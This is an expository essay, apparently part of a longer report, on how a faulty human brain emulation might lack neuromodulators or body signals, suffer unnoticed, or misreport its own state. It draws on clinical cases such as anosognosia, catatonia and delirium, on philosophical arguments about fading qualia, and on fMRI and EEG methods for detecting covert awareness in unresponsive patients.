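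The 2026 model in *Quantitative anatomy and biophysical modeling of ascending neuromodulatory systems* goes further. Its builders measured the density of neuromodulator fibres in the cortex of two-week-old rats and added simplified versions to a simulated patch of 163,528 neurons. They started each run with slow, sleep-like waves and then made the fibres fire about 20 times a second:

| Chemical | Fibres added | Effect on excitatory cells | Drop in slow-wave power |
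|---|---|---|---|
| Acetylcholine | 281 | excites deep layers, inhibits upper ones | 68% |
| Dopamine | 102 | excites deep layers, inhibits upper ones | about 49% |
| Serotonin | 53 | inhibits deep layers | about 87% |

A few hundred fibres can therefore change the state of a large circuit, and none of the three chemicals has a purely excitatory effect. The builders set the effects on each cell type from earlier experiments, so the simulation only tested the effect on the network. The acetylcholine result matches recordings from living animals, at least when the chemical acts at synapses. When the builders let it spread more widely and activated 90% of the fibres, the slow waves almost vanished, which does not happen in animals. They had no comparable recordings for dopamine or serotonin in this region, and took most of their dopamine values from a different part of the cortex. Nobody knows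 the effective concentrations of these chemicals between cells, and the model leaves out the chains of reactions they start inside cells.

Bossard and colleagues point out that "whole-brain" in human brain modeling usually means the cortex, and may exclude the brainstem and other deep structures. Those regions contain most of the cells that release neuromodulators.

### Dopamine and the drive to act

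In Parkinson's disease, dopamine neurons die over many years and the brain partly adapts. A closer parallel to an emulation that starts without dopamine is a group of young people in California who in 1982 injected synthetic heroin contaminated with MPTP. It destroyed their dopamine neurons, and they soon became almost unable to move or speak. Doctors first thought one man had catatonic schizophrenia. Then a neurologist noticed his fingers moving and gave him a pencil, and he slowly wrote that he knew what he wanted to do but couldn't do it. L-DOPA, which the brain converts into dopamine, got the patients moving again, but it soon caused serious side effects.

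L-DOPA had a more famous success with survivors of encephalitis lethargica, an epidemic brain disease of uncertain cause that spread from about 1917. Many survivors developed parkinsonism, and some spent decades nearly motionless in hospitals. When the neurologist Oliver Sacks gave L-DOPA to a group of them in New York in 1969, several began to walk and talk within days or weeks. Many later developed tics, agitation or hallucinations, or switched abruptly between frenzy and immobility. These were case histories without a comparison group, but they suggest that restoring dopamine after a long absence can cause new problems. An emulation whose neurons had become more sensitive to make up for missing dopamine might react similarly if engineers suddenly supplied the normal amount.

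L-DOPA restores a good deal of movement even though it doesn't reproduce the natural timing of dopamine signals. Holding dopamine constant at about the right level might therefore protect an emulation from the worst loss of movement. It probably wouldn't be enough for normal learning from rewards, which seems to depend on brief bursts of dopamine.

People with akinetic mutism are awake but do not start to move or speak. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* calls it the most disabling disorder of motivation and notes that patients can still sense and move. A patient may swat a fly or, as *Differential Diagnosis and Management of Incomplete Locked-In Syndrome after Traumatic Brain Injury* describes, suddenly answer a ringing phone. The usual cause is damage to the frontal lobes or to deeper structures connected with them, but the damage need not be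 permanent. *Reversible Akinetic Mutism after Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Haemorrhage* reports two patients who recovered quickly, probably because swelling and pressure had only disrupted the region involved.

Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues (2019), in *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, followed a 26-year-old man with a related condition, loss of psychic self-activation. A heroin overdose had stopped his circulation and damaged his striatum on both sides. He didn't speak or start any activity unless prompted, but could briefly raise his voice on request. When doctors questioned him, he described complete mental emptiness, and he showed little anxiety. L-DOPA made no difference, presumably because the cells that should have responded to dopamine were damaged. Three years later he went shopping, chose films to watch and said he had started dreaming again.

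Both he and the man with the pencil were still and nearly silent, but only one of them was struggling to act. An emulation in either condition might produce no output until someone gave it a task, like a healthy program waiting for input. Testers could learn something by prompting it, though an emulation with severe parkinsonism might not respond.

### Catatonia

Catatonia produces a similar stillness, but what people experience during it varies more. People with it may also hold one posture for hours, resist being moved or repeat movements without an obvious purpose. It has no single chemical cause. Lorazepam, which strengthens inhibition through GABA receptors, often relieves it, while drugs that block dopamine can make it worse. The receptor disease described earlier can also cause it.

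Dawkins, Cruden-Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Catatonia Psychopathology and Phenomenology in a Large Dataset*, searched London health records and found 1,456 patients with catatonia. Only 68 had any record of what the experience was like. Of these, 34 described distress, and 24 of the 34 described fear. One man stood in the same position for hours, saying it hurt, but would not let himself move. Another had been mute because voices told him his head would explode if he moved.

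These 68 people are less than 5% of the group, and doctors may have written down the most striking accounts, so the true share who felt fear could be higher or lower. Georg Northoff and colleagues questioned 24 recovered patients directly, and half recalled overwhelming emotions, especially fear. In a later comparison, catatonic patients were less aware than Parkinson's patients of their movement problems but much more aware of their emotional distress. *German version of the Northoff scale for subjective experience in catatonia (NSSC-dv)* cites a more recent study that also found overwhelming anxiety.

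Many patients could describe their catatonia only afterwards. In the records that Dawkins and colleagues examined, 21 of 24 retrospective accounts showed some memory of it, but only 19 of 49 accounts from the time clearly showed awareness of it. If testers decided that a silent emulation had crashed, shut it down and restored an earlier saved state, they would delete the only memory of what had happened. Processor activity would not reveal whether the emulation was conscious, since the computer does much the same work for a terrified emulation as for an unconscious one.

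Catatonia can also alternate with agitation. Of the 925 patients who had been immobile, 105 also had a period of excitement in the same episode. By analogy, an emulation might switch between no output and excessive output, and engineers might look for two separate software faults even if both came from the same condition.

### Acetylcholine and delirium

Delirium is a sudden, fluctuating disturbance of attention and awareness, common in older people who are ill or have had surgery. Drugs that block acetylcholine can cause it, and physostigmine, which raises acetylcholine, can reverse delirium from those drugs. Low acetylcholine is therefore a plausible cause of other cases too, but raising it doesn't reliably help. In 2010 Maarten van Eijk and colleagues stopped a trial of rivastigmine, which also raises acetylcholine, in intensive-care patients with delirium, because more people had died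 in the treated group. Infection, inflammation and poor oxygen supply can also contribute to delirium, so low acetylcholine is probably only part of the explanation.

Recordings of brain activity during delirium typically show unusually slow waves. In the rat model, acetylcholine suppressed such waves, so an emulation whose cortex lacked it might produce them and be confused or drowsy as a result. Fly models offer little guidance because acetylcholine is the main fast excitatory transmitter in flies, and the models include it only in that role.

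In *The subjective experiences of patients recovering from delirium in acute geriatric care*, patients called their fear "indescribable" and "inhuman", and 27 of 77 could describe hallucinations or dreamlike experiences in detail. William Breitbart and colleagues found in 2002 that cancer patients who had been withdrawn during delirium recalled about as much distress as those who had been agitated. An emulation might therefore be frightened without showing it. Because delirium comes and goes, an emulation might also pass a test in the morning and be badly confused by the evening.

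### Serotonin, dopamine and low mood

An emulation without serotonin might not be depressed. Reserpine, which empties neurons of serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline, seemed to cause depression in some people who took it for high blood pressure in the 1950s. But in a 1955 trial by David Davies and Michael Shepherd, it helped anxious and depressed patients.

Researchers can also lower serotonin for a few hours with a drink that lacks tryptophan, the amino acid the body uses to make serotonin. In 1990 Pedro Delgado and colleagues tried this with 21 people who had recovered from depression on antidepressants, and 14 of them temporarily relapsed. When Henricus Ruhé and colleagues pooled the depletion experiments in 2007, they found that mood did not fall in healthy people without a family history of depression. It fell slightly in healthy people with such a history, and more in people who had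 recovered from depression and no longer took medication.

Low serotonin therefore seems to bring out a vulnerability in some people instead of causing sadness directly. Leaving serotonin out might depress one person's emulation but not another's. But these experiments reduced serotonin only partly and briefly, so they can't show what its complete and permanent absence would do.

When someone takes an antidepressant, an opioid painkiller or a sedative every day, their brain adapts to the drug. If a scan captured those adaptations but the model left out the drug, the emulation might start in withdrawal.

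### Signals from a body that is not there

Leaving out a body signal can have a stronger effect than reducing it, because some brain circuits are active unless a signal holds them back. Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin, which restrains neurons that drive hunger. Children born unable to make leptin are constantly and intensely hungry, however much they eat. When Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues gave leptin to a nine-year-old girl with this condition in 1999, her appetite fell and she lost weight. An emulation with working hunger circuits but no value for leptin might feel as if it were starving, even after simulated meals.

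The level of carbon dioxide in the blood normally drives breathing, and too much causes a desperate urge to breathe. In 2013 Justin Feinstein and colleagues asked three people with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain to inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide. All three panicked, even though the amygdala is important for many other kinds of fear. People with congenital central hypoventilation syndrome, whose brains hardly respond to carbon dioxide, feel little or no urge to breathe when its level rises. An emulation without a carbon dioxide signal might therefore feel nothing unusual, while one with the signal set too high might feel as if it were suffocating.

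For each missing signal, builders would have to find out what the receiving circuit does without it. Setting every missing input to zero would be simple to program, but zero can represent either a starving body or a comfortable one.

### Pain without pain receptors

Pain usually begins when receptors in the skin, muscles or organs detect damage, but removing these receptors from a simulated body may not be enough to prevent an emulation from being in pain. In the fly model, Asis delivered punishment without any pain sensors by stimulating cells further along the pathway. This isn't evidence that the model felt pain, but it shows that a brain model can process punishment signals that don't come from its body.

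People with central post-stroke pain provide more direct evidence. *Pain Following Stroke* attributes the condition to damage to the pathways inside the brain and spinal cord that carry bodily sensations. Patients may feel burning or freezing in a healthy arm, or find a light touch unbearable. *Somatosensory Profile of Central Post Stroke Pain of Thalamic Origin* reports that it affects 1 to 12% of patients after strokes in these pathways, and 25 to 33% after strokes in the thalamus, which relays sensations to the cortex.

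Estimates of how many stroke patients in general have central pain depend on who is counted and how certain the diagnosis must be. *Opioids in Post-stroke Pain* cites a population-based study that found definite central pain in 3.5% of patients, or 5.8% including probable cases. Gulati, Sara and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence and Clinical Patterns of Central Post-stroke Pain Syndrome*, diagnosed it in 100 of 720 hospital patients, or 13.9%.

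Phantom limb pain, which people feel in a missing limb, is far more common. Limakatso, Bedwell and colleagues (2020), in *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain*, pooled earlier studies and estimated that 64% of people with amputations have it. A later South African survey, also titled *The prevalence and risk factors for phantom limb pain*, found a prevalence of 72%, with a higher risk for people who had persistent pain before the amputation. If a person's brain was already prone to such pain, the emulation might inherit that tendency.

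Phantom limb pain is a less exact parallel for an emulation than pain after a stroke. The missing limb's receptors are gone, but the cut nerves remain in the stump, and in some patients numbing them or the nearby nerve roots temporarily stops the pain. An emulation without a simulated body would have no such nerves. Central pain can arise from a disturbed pathway in the brain, which split errors, weak inhibition or a poor model of the thalamus could all plausibly produce. Most people with a thalamic stroke don't develop central pain, though, so damage to the pathway is not enough by itself. These figures can't be used to estimate the risk for an emulation, but they show that a lack of pain receptors doesn't prove it feels no pain.

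### When the signal was never there

Most of these patients had a signal and lost it. An emulation might never have had dopamine or a stomach in any of its runs, so people born without a signal may seem the better comparison. They often fare differently from people who lost one. People born without working pain receptors usually feel no physical pain, although in 2005 Nicolas Danziger and Jean-Claude Willer described a woman with this condition who had a headache, the only pain of her life, after her brother died. Phantom limbs are also less common in people born without a limb. In 1997 Ronald Melzack and colleagues found them in about a fifth of this group.

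Children with AADC deficiency lack an enzyme needed to make dopamine and serotonin. Their dopamine neurons survive, according to *Gene therapy in the putamen for curing AADC deficiency and Parkinson's disease*, and symptoms begin at an average age of 2.7 months. Most are severely disabled. *Current Clinical Applications of In Vivo Gene Therapy with AAVs* describes the first four patients to receive gene therapy. Before treatment, none could speak or hold up their head, and their carers reported marked irritability. So a brain that has never had normal dopamine or serotonin levels can still show signs of distress. These children may still make some of both chemicals, though, so the comparison doesn't extend to an emulation that leaves them out completely.

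Gene therapy can help even after years without the normal supply of a brain chemical. Of seven children aged four to nine in *Gene therapy for aromatic L-amino acid decarboxylase deficiency*, six had normal head control a year after treatment and four could sit without support. In *Long-term efficacy and safety of eladocagene exuparvovec in patients with AADC deficiency*, all 26 patients improved, and younger patients improved more. If emulations that learn respond similarly, engineers should restore a missing chemical early.

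Unlike these children, an emulated adult would have wiring copied from a brain that had adjusted its connections to dopamine, hormones and a body over decades. If these were missing when the emulation started, the effect would be closer to a sudden loss than to a condition present from birth. People poisoned by MPTP are therefore probably a better guide to the effects of missing dopamine.

That comparison also depends on how the builders set the model's parameters. If they fitted the model to recordings from a living person, the neurons' settings might already include the average effect of that person's dopamine. The emulation would then behave as though its dopamine level were fixed, perhaps at the level that went with the person's mood during the recordings.

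## Would the emulation know that something was wrong?

The simplest way to check on an emulation would be to ask it how it feels. But some people with brain damage sincerely give false descriptions of themselves, and a construction error might have the same effect. An emulation could say it was fine when it wasn't, or explain its odd behaviour with a story it had unknowingly made up.

### Paralysed people who say they can move

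A stroke in the right half of the brain can paralyse a person's left side and leave them unaware of the paralysis. Neurologists call this anosognosia for hemiplegia. Anosognosia is unawareness or denial of one's own deficit, caused by brain damage, and hemiplegia is paralysis of one side of the body. Moore (2016), in *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?*, quotes a description of one such patient, CR, who always claimed that she could move her left arm. When doctors asked her to move it, she tried, and after a few seconds "appeared to be satisfied with her performance".

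Some patients admit to a small problem but blame a sprain or a fracture. Langer and Bogousslavsky (2025), in *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, note that these explanations can become more elaborate when a doctor challenges them. The same patients may describe their other ailments correctly, such as back pain or a hernia. Patients may also act in ways that contradict what they say. According to Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, some admit they are paralysed but try to walk, while others deny it but stay in bed.

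Estimates of how common anosognosia is depend heavily on the test. Simioni, Basilico and Gandola (2025), in *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions*, give a range of 13 to 58% of patients with right-hemisphere damage, or about 10 to 32% if researchers exclude those who acknowledge their weakness as soon as they are asked. Kim, Park and Kim (2025), in *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, put the figure at 20 to 30% after right-hemisphere strokes. The condition often fades within a few weeks. It can also fluctuate during testing, and Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro (2025), in *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia*, warn that a patient can answer correctly and become unaware again moments later.

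Doctors long thought that anosognosia was rare after damage to the left hemisphere, partly because such damage often impairs language and the usual test is an interview. Simioni and colleagues describe a comparison of two tests in 42 patients with such damage. The interview was unsuitable for 22 of them and detected anosognosia in 10% of the rest. A test that used drawings and a rating scale was unsuitable for 12 and detected it in 40%. By analogy, testers who relied on conversation might miss anosognosia in an emulation with impaired language.

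### Why the patients don't notice

One group of explanations starts with how the brain monitors movement. When a person decides to move an arm, the brain sends a command to the muscles and uses a copy of that command to predict what the movement will feel like. It then compares the prediction with feedback from the arm. People usually correct small mismatches without noticing them, but a large one makes them aware that the movement has failed.

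Researchers disagree about which step goes wrong in anosognosia. Kenneth Heilman proposed that patients no longer form an intention to move, so their brains predict no movement and find no mismatch. Chris Frith and colleagues thought that the intention and prediction survive, but that too little feedback gets through to contradict the prediction. Anna Berti and colleagues proposed that the damage affects the comparison between predicted and actual movement.

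Garbarini, Rabuffetti and colleagues (2012), in *'Moving' a paralysed hand*, tested whether the intention to move survives. When healthy people draw circles with the left hand and straight lines with the right, the lines become slightly oval. Three blindfolded patients with anosognosia tried this, and the lines drawn by their healthy right hands became about as oval, even though their left hands never moved. Five patients who knew they were paralysed did not show the effect. At least the three with anosognosia therefore seem to have planned the movement, which is evidence against Heilman's explanation.

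The intention to move can even override what patients see. In a 2008 experiment that Jenkinson and Fotopoulou describe, eight paralysed patients, four of them with anosognosia, looked at a realistic rubber hand that they took for their own left hand. When told to move the hand, the patients with anosognosia were more likely than the others to say that it had moved when it hadn't. But when they expected an experimenter to move it, they could correctly report that it had stayed still. They could evidently see the hand, so inattention to the left side doesn't explain their false reports.

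In *The physiology of motor delusions in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, Gandola and Bottini (2014) found that activity in undamaged movement areas preceded the false belief of having moved. Patients without anosognosia had less of this activity.

A faulty comparison could explain why someone misjudges a movement while attempting it, but not why the belief persists through weeks of falls. *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* (Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues, 2021) therefore studied how 11 patients with anosognosia learned from failure. The patients rated from 0 to 10 how well they could do a two-handed task, such as putting on gloves, then tried it, rated the attempt, and rated their ability again. They did this once with the object on their right and once on their left, the side that stroke patients like these often neglect.

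Most of the patients recognised that they had failed, whether the object was on the left or the right. Their final rating of their ability stayed close to their rating of the attempt when the object was on the right, but rose again when it was on the left. With objects on the left, they had noticed the failure without concluding that they would fail next time.

Kirsch and colleagues tried to predict the final rating with a formula that gives the failure less weight in patients with more severe neglect:

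$$\text{final rating} = \text{first rating} + \frac{\text{attempt rating} - \text{first rating}}{1+\nu}$$

Here ν measures the patient's neglect. Suppose a patient first gives a rating of 8 and then rates the attempt at 2. The final rating is 2 with no neglect (ν = 0) and 6 if ν is 2. On the left side, this formula predicted patients' answers better than one based on their stated confidence. The result is tentative because there were only 11 patients, but it suggests that asking an emulation how sure it is might not reveal how much it has learned from its mistakes.

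Anosognosia probably needs more than one fault, as the two-factor account claims delusions do. Pacella, Foulon and colleagues (2019), in *Anosognosia for hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome*, attribute it to broken connections within three systems, which deal with movement, emotion and attention. Split errors in a wiring map also break connections, so they could plausibly both disable an emulation and prevent it from noticing.

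An emulation might stop noticing its errors even if the brain model had no faults. *Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* reports that healthy people get worse at noticing their own movement errors after practising with unreliable visual feedback. An emulation in a crude simulated body might likewise learn to ignore real failures.

### Blindness, false memories and invented reasons

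People with Anton syndrome are blind but believe that they can see. The usual cause is damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain, and their eyes may still react normally to light. *Anton's syndrome due to cerebrovascular disease* (Maddula, Lutton and Keegan, 2009) describes an 83-year-old woman who walked into objects, denied any loss of sight and gave invented accounts of her surroundings. The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote about a woman who had gone blind and kept asking to be taken out, saying that the house was dark.

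Nobody knows why patients with Anton's syndrome deny their blindness. *Anton's Syndrome due to Bilateral Ischemic Occipital Lobe Strokes* suggests that damage to fibres in the parietal lobe may often be responsible, because it disconnects brain regions from one another. An emulation with a similar fault might describe a familiar room correctly from memory, so testers would have to show it scenes that it couldn't guess.

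Confabulation is inventing an account without meaning to deceive, and it can also affect memory. It often follows damage to the lower part of the frontal lobes, for example after a burst blood vessel. The neurologist Armin Schnider described a woman in hospital who insisted on going home to feed her baby, although her child was over 30.

In 1996 Schnider and colleagues asked patients to point out any pictures that appeared more than once in a series. They later repeated the test with the same pictures and told the patients to count only repeats within the new series. Patients who acted on false memories wrongly picked many pictures that they had seen before only in the first series, far more than other patients with poor memory did. The confabulating patients seemed to have trouble telling which memories were relevant to the present. An emulation would wake with memories that stopped at the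 scan, so testers could easily mistake this symptom for ordinary confusion about the date.

People can also invent reasons for their own actions. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, which joins the two hemispheres. In most of these split-brain patients, only the left hemisphere can produce speech. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken claw to the left hemisphere of one such patient, PS, and a snowy scene to his right hemisphere. When they asked him to choose related pictures, his right hand pointed to a chicken and his left to a shovel.

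When they asked why, PS said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The hemisphere that controlled his speech had no information about the snow, but he stated his explanation as fact. Langer and Bogousslavsky describe a theory that something similar happens in anosognosia, when damage partly cuts the left hemisphere off from the right. An emulation may likewise give a fluent and sensible explanation for its behaviour and be wrong about the cause.

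### Pain without distress, and tears without sadness

The patients described so far were wrong about facts that a doctor can check. Suffering is harder to judge, because reports of pain, visible distress and unpleasant feelings don't always occur together.

People with pain asymbolia can feel pain but don't seem to mind it. In 1988 Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients who developed it after brain damage that included the insula, a region folded beneath the surface of the cortex. The patients could tell when something was painful, but they didn't pull away properly, and some smiled or laughed. The researchers suggested that the damage had separated the sensation of pain from the emotional response to it. The philosopher Colin Klein thinks instead that such patients have lost a more general concern for their bodies, since they may also ignore threats. On either view, an emulation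 with similar damage could truthfully say it was in pain without being distressed.

In pathological crying, the outward signs of distress appear with little or no sadness. It can follow a stroke or accompany diseases such as multiple sclerosis. People may sob uncontrollably at something trivial and explain afterwards that they weren't sad. The probable cause is damage to pathways that regulate the brainstem circuits for crying. However, in 2001 Josef Parvizi and colleagues described a man who, after a stroke, cried or laughed for no reason and sometimes began to feel the matching emotion if an episode lasted long enough.

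The catatonic patients from the previous section had the opposite problem, since some were terrified but could not show it:

| Condition | What the person says at the time | What others see | What the person seems to feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain asymbolia | that it hurts | little reaction, or a smile | pain with little distress |
| Pathological crying | that they are not sad | sobbing | little or no sadness |
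| Catatonia, in some patients | nothing | stillness | intense fear |

The last column depends on what patients said, either at the time or after they recovered. Doctors can contradict a claim about a paralysed arm by examining the arm, but they have no such check on a claim about sadness. When people with pathological crying say they aren't sad, doctors believe them largely because their judgement is otherwise sound and many of them independently report the same thing. The first human emulation would have no comparable group to support its account.

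### Would even a perfect emulation feel anything?

An emulation might also report feelings without having any experiences. The best-known argument that a perfect copy would have experiences is in the philosopher David Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). He defends the principle of organisational invariance, that any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of experiences, whatever they are made of. Two systems share this organisation if their parts interact and respond to inputs in the same way.

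The argument starts by assuming that the principle is false, and that a silicon copy of someone's brain would have no experiences. Surgeons could then replace the living brain's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person would behave the same way throughout, and would say and believe the same things. But they would have experiences (which philosophers call qualia) at the start and none at the end.

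Chalmers concludes that experience would probably not fade at all as the surgeons replace the neurons, because he finds both alternatives implausible. One is that all experience vanishes when they replace one particular neuron, but he thinks such a tiny change shouldn't make so large a difference. The other is that experience fades gradually. Halfway through, the person might look at a bright red shirt and have only a faint pink experience, but still sincerely insist that it was bright red. They would be rational and attentive, with nothing wrong in how their brain worked, yet they would be mistaken about nearly everything they were experiencing.

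He thinks fading is very unlikely under the actual laws of nature, not that it is logically impossible. His reason is that rational people who are paying attention are generally right about such basic features of their experience. He accepts that people who deny their blindness are an exception, but their brains are not working properly.

A faulty emulation is an exception for the same reason. The argument applies only if every replacement part does exactly what the original did, and a construction error that causes symptoms means that some part doesn't. The emulation's experiences might therefore differ from the original's, and its beliefs about them might be wrong, as in Anton syndrome. So the argument is no reason to trust a faulty emulation that says it feels fine.

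If the argument shows that a perfect emulation would have experiences, it also gives some reason to think that a slightly faulty one would. It would be odd if a small error in one synaptic weight abolished all experience, just as it would be odd if replacing a single neuron did.

Some philosophers reject the argument even for perfect copies. In 1992, John Searle imagined the same gradual replacement and thought that a patient might find that they were going blind and try to say so, but hear their own voice say, "I see a red object." Chalmers replies that the patient's thoughts would then have changed although the organisation of their brain had not, so the new thoughts would have no physical basis in how the brain works.

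The argument also relies on people noticing large changes in their own experience. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, objects to a related thought experiment, in which someone switches a person back and forth between a neural circuit and a silicon one. If the signals reaching the front of the brain stay exactly the same, he sees nothing absurd in the person's experience changing without their noticing. A sceptic could add that anyone who distrusts the finished silicon copy's reports has little reason to trust those of a half-replaced brain.

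Mogensen argues in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that one can resist the argument's conclusion if the boundary between conscious and unconscious is vague and conscious brain activity depends in a particular way on the brain as a whole. He also points out that Chalmers's principle is compatible with the possibility that only neurons and similar cells can have the required organisation. In that case, the principle would be true but no machine would be conscious.

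Others accept that causal organisation matters but doubt that running a program reproduces it. According to Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another. Tononi and Christof Koch argued in 2015 that an ordinary computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a human brain perfectly, because its circuits are connected so differently. On this theory, a chip whose physical parts were connected like neurons might be conscious while an ordinary computer running the same model was not. The two emulations could give identical answers, so asking them how they felt couldn't settle which theory was right.

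### What self-report is still good for

Self-report can help testers find faults even if the testers can't be sure that the emulation has experiences. Before the scan, the original person could repeatedly answer questions about mood, pain and abilities over many days. If the person had always rated their pain between 1 and 3 out of 10 and the emulation rated its own at 8, something would probably have changed.

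A matching answer is less informative. An emulation with anosognosia might say that its left arm was fine because the original's arm had been. Langer and Bogousslavsky note that patients often base their false beliefs on memories of their earlier lives, and an emulation would remember how it had answered before the scan. Testers could reduce this problem by asking about new tasks. They could also keep some of the original's answers from before a practice session or an illness, to see how much the original's answers normally varied.

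Testers should also ask about things they can check. The drawing test for anosognosia includes actions that nobody could perform, to catch patients who claim they can do everything. It compares the patient's other ratings with a carer's. An emulation could take a similar test. As in the study by Kirsch and colleagues, it should rate its ability before trying a task, rate the attempt, and then predict how it would do next time. Testers who stopped after the second rating might wrongly conclude that it understood its problem.

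Engineers would have an advantage over doctors here, because they could record every signal in the emulation. If the emulation claimed to have moved an arm that had stayed still, they could look for the command to move, the feedback from the arm and any response to the mismatch. This could show which step had failed, if they knew where in the model to look.

Accurate answers about one ability don't guarantee accurate answers about another. Some patients with a paralysed arm and leg know that the leg is paralysed but don't know that the arm is. An emulation that answered every question about its movement and vision accurately might still be wrong about its mood.

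Changing the point of view can help patients recognize a deficit. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou report that some patients overrate their own ability to walk but answer correctly when an examiner asks how well the examiner could walk in the patient's present state. They also describe a woman with severe anosognosia who watched a video of herself failing to use her left arm. She became aware of her paralysis at once, and the change lasted. Her mood also fell, and she later said that she had kept hoping she could move.

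Kim and colleagues reviewed nine small studies of treatments for patients who were unaware of their impairments. They found it most promising to show patients videos of themselves and have them practise analysing their errors, but one patient who improved dramatically after watching videos later relapsed. Engineers could easily show an emulation a recording of its own behaviour. If it then changed its account, they would know not to rely on its earlier answers, though the recording might also have made it more distressed.

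An emulation's most useful reports may be those that change when engineers change the suspected fault. Suppose an emulation says it feels afraid, and the engineers suspect weak inhibition in the amygdala. They could start eight runs from the same saved state, four with the fault and four with it corrected, without telling the emulation or the interviewer which was which. If the fault made no difference, the four highest fear ratings would all come from the faulty runs only one time in 70.

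Such a result would be good evidence that the fault affected what the emulation said. But the fault might have changed only its words and not its feelings, just as brain damage can make people with pathological crying shed tears without feeling sad. Testers could check whether the emulation also avoided things it used to approach, or whether its attention kept returning to possible threats. If neither had changed, they would have less reason to think that it was afraid, and more reason to look for a fault in how it produced its answers.

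## How do clinicians detect awareness and distress in people who cannot communicate?

When a patient doesn't respond at all, doctors look for awareness in slight movements, in brain activity that follows an instruction, or in how the cortex reacts to a magnetic pulse. Following an instruction requires hearing, understanding and effort, none of which the pulse test needs. But brain activity that follows an instruction is much closer to an answer from the patient.

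Being conscious here means having any experience at all. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (2026) distinguishes this from connectedness, which is experience of one's surroundings, and from responsiveness, which is a visible reaction. The three don't always occur together. A dreaming person is conscious but largely disconnected. Surgical doses of ketamine can leave people unresponsive and cut off from their senses. Yet Bayne, Seth and Massimini note in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* (2020) that the drug sometimes gives these people vivid and terrifying experiences. People have covert awareness if they are conscious but their behaviour shows no sign of it.

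### Coma and the conditions that resemble it

| Condition | Eyes | Signs of awareness at the bedside |
|---|---|---|
| Coma | closed, even when doctors try to wake the patient | none |
| Vegetative state, or unresponsive wakefulness syndrome | open for part of the day | none, only reflexes |
| Minimally conscious state | open for part of the day | inconsistent but definite, such as following a moving object or obeying some commands |
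| Locked-in syndrome | open | full awareness, but usually only blinks and vertical eye movements to show it |

Coma rarely lasts more than a few weeks. Patients who survive it either recover or enter one of the other states. Locked-in syndrome follows damage to the front of the pons, a part of the brainstem that carries commands from the brain to the muscles. Some locked-in patients lose even their eye movements. Bayne and colleagues also describe severe cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, an inflammation of the nerves, in which paralysis is so complete that it looks like brain death. Some of these patients later recalled being vividly conscious while paralysed.

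Doctors tell the states apart with the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, a standard examination that tests hearing, vision, movement, speech, communication and arousal. Less systematic examinations miss many conscious patients. In 2009 Caroline Schnakers and colleagues used the scale on 44 patients whose doctors had agreed that they were vegetative, and found signs of consciousness in 18.

Some movements are too small for examiners to see. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* (2025) describes a program that tracked the faces of 37 comatose patients while they heard commands such as "open your eyes". It detected eye-opening in 30 of 36 patients, compared with 25 for clinicians, and about four days earlier. Some people whose awareness seems covert may therefore be responding with movements that nobody has noticed.

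### Commands that only the brain follows

In 2006 Adrian Owen and colleagues used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, to scan a 23-year-old woman who had been in a vegetative state for five months after a severe head injury. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* (2024) describes how they asked her to imagine playing tennis, and then to imagine walking through the rooms of her home. Each task activated different regions of her brain, the same regions as in healthy volunteers.

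Critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered the patient's brain activity automatically. Owen's team answered in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* (2007) that the activity could not have occurred without awareness. It lasted the full 30 seconds of each task, whereas a word heard passively should cause only a brief response. This is a strong reply, but it shows only that the patient could understand and follow an instruction, not what else she was experiencing.

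In 2010, Martin Monti and colleagues asked 54 patients to imagine playing tennis and walking through their homes. Five could change their brain activity on request, and four of those five had a diagnosis of vegetative state. The researchers then asked one man, with whom nobody could communicate at the bedside, yes-or-no questions about his family. He was to imagine tennis for yes and walking through his home for no. He answered five of six questions correctly and gave no clear response to the sixth. Someone guessing would get five answers right one time in 32.

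Researchers can also use the method to ask about pain. In 2012 Owen's team asked Scott Routley, a Canadian who had seemed vegetative for 12 years, whether he was in any pain. His brain activity indicated that he was not. For a few patients, doctors can therefore get something close to an ordinary report of distress, although each answer requires an MRI scanner and several minutes.

Electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, is much easier to use in intensive care. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Hidden Consciousness Detectable with EEG Just Days after Brain Injury* describes a 2019 study in which Jan Claassen and colleagues tested 104 patients with recent brain injuries. The patients were not paralysed, but they couldn't talk or obey commands. Several times a day, researchers asked them to keep opening and closing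 a hand, or to stop. They then used a computer to look for a reliable difference in the EEG between the two commands.

The researchers found one in 16 patients, or 15%. These patients did better than the others:

| Outcome | Covert response to commands | No covert response |
|---|---|---|
| Followed spoken commands before leaving hospital | 50% | 26% |
| Could function independently for up to eight hours a day after a year | 44% | 14% |
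| Died within a year | about a third | about a third |

But far more patients had no covert response to the commands, so they still made up 12 of the 19 people who could function independently after a year. A doctor who took a negative result to mean that recovery was hopeless would often be wrong.

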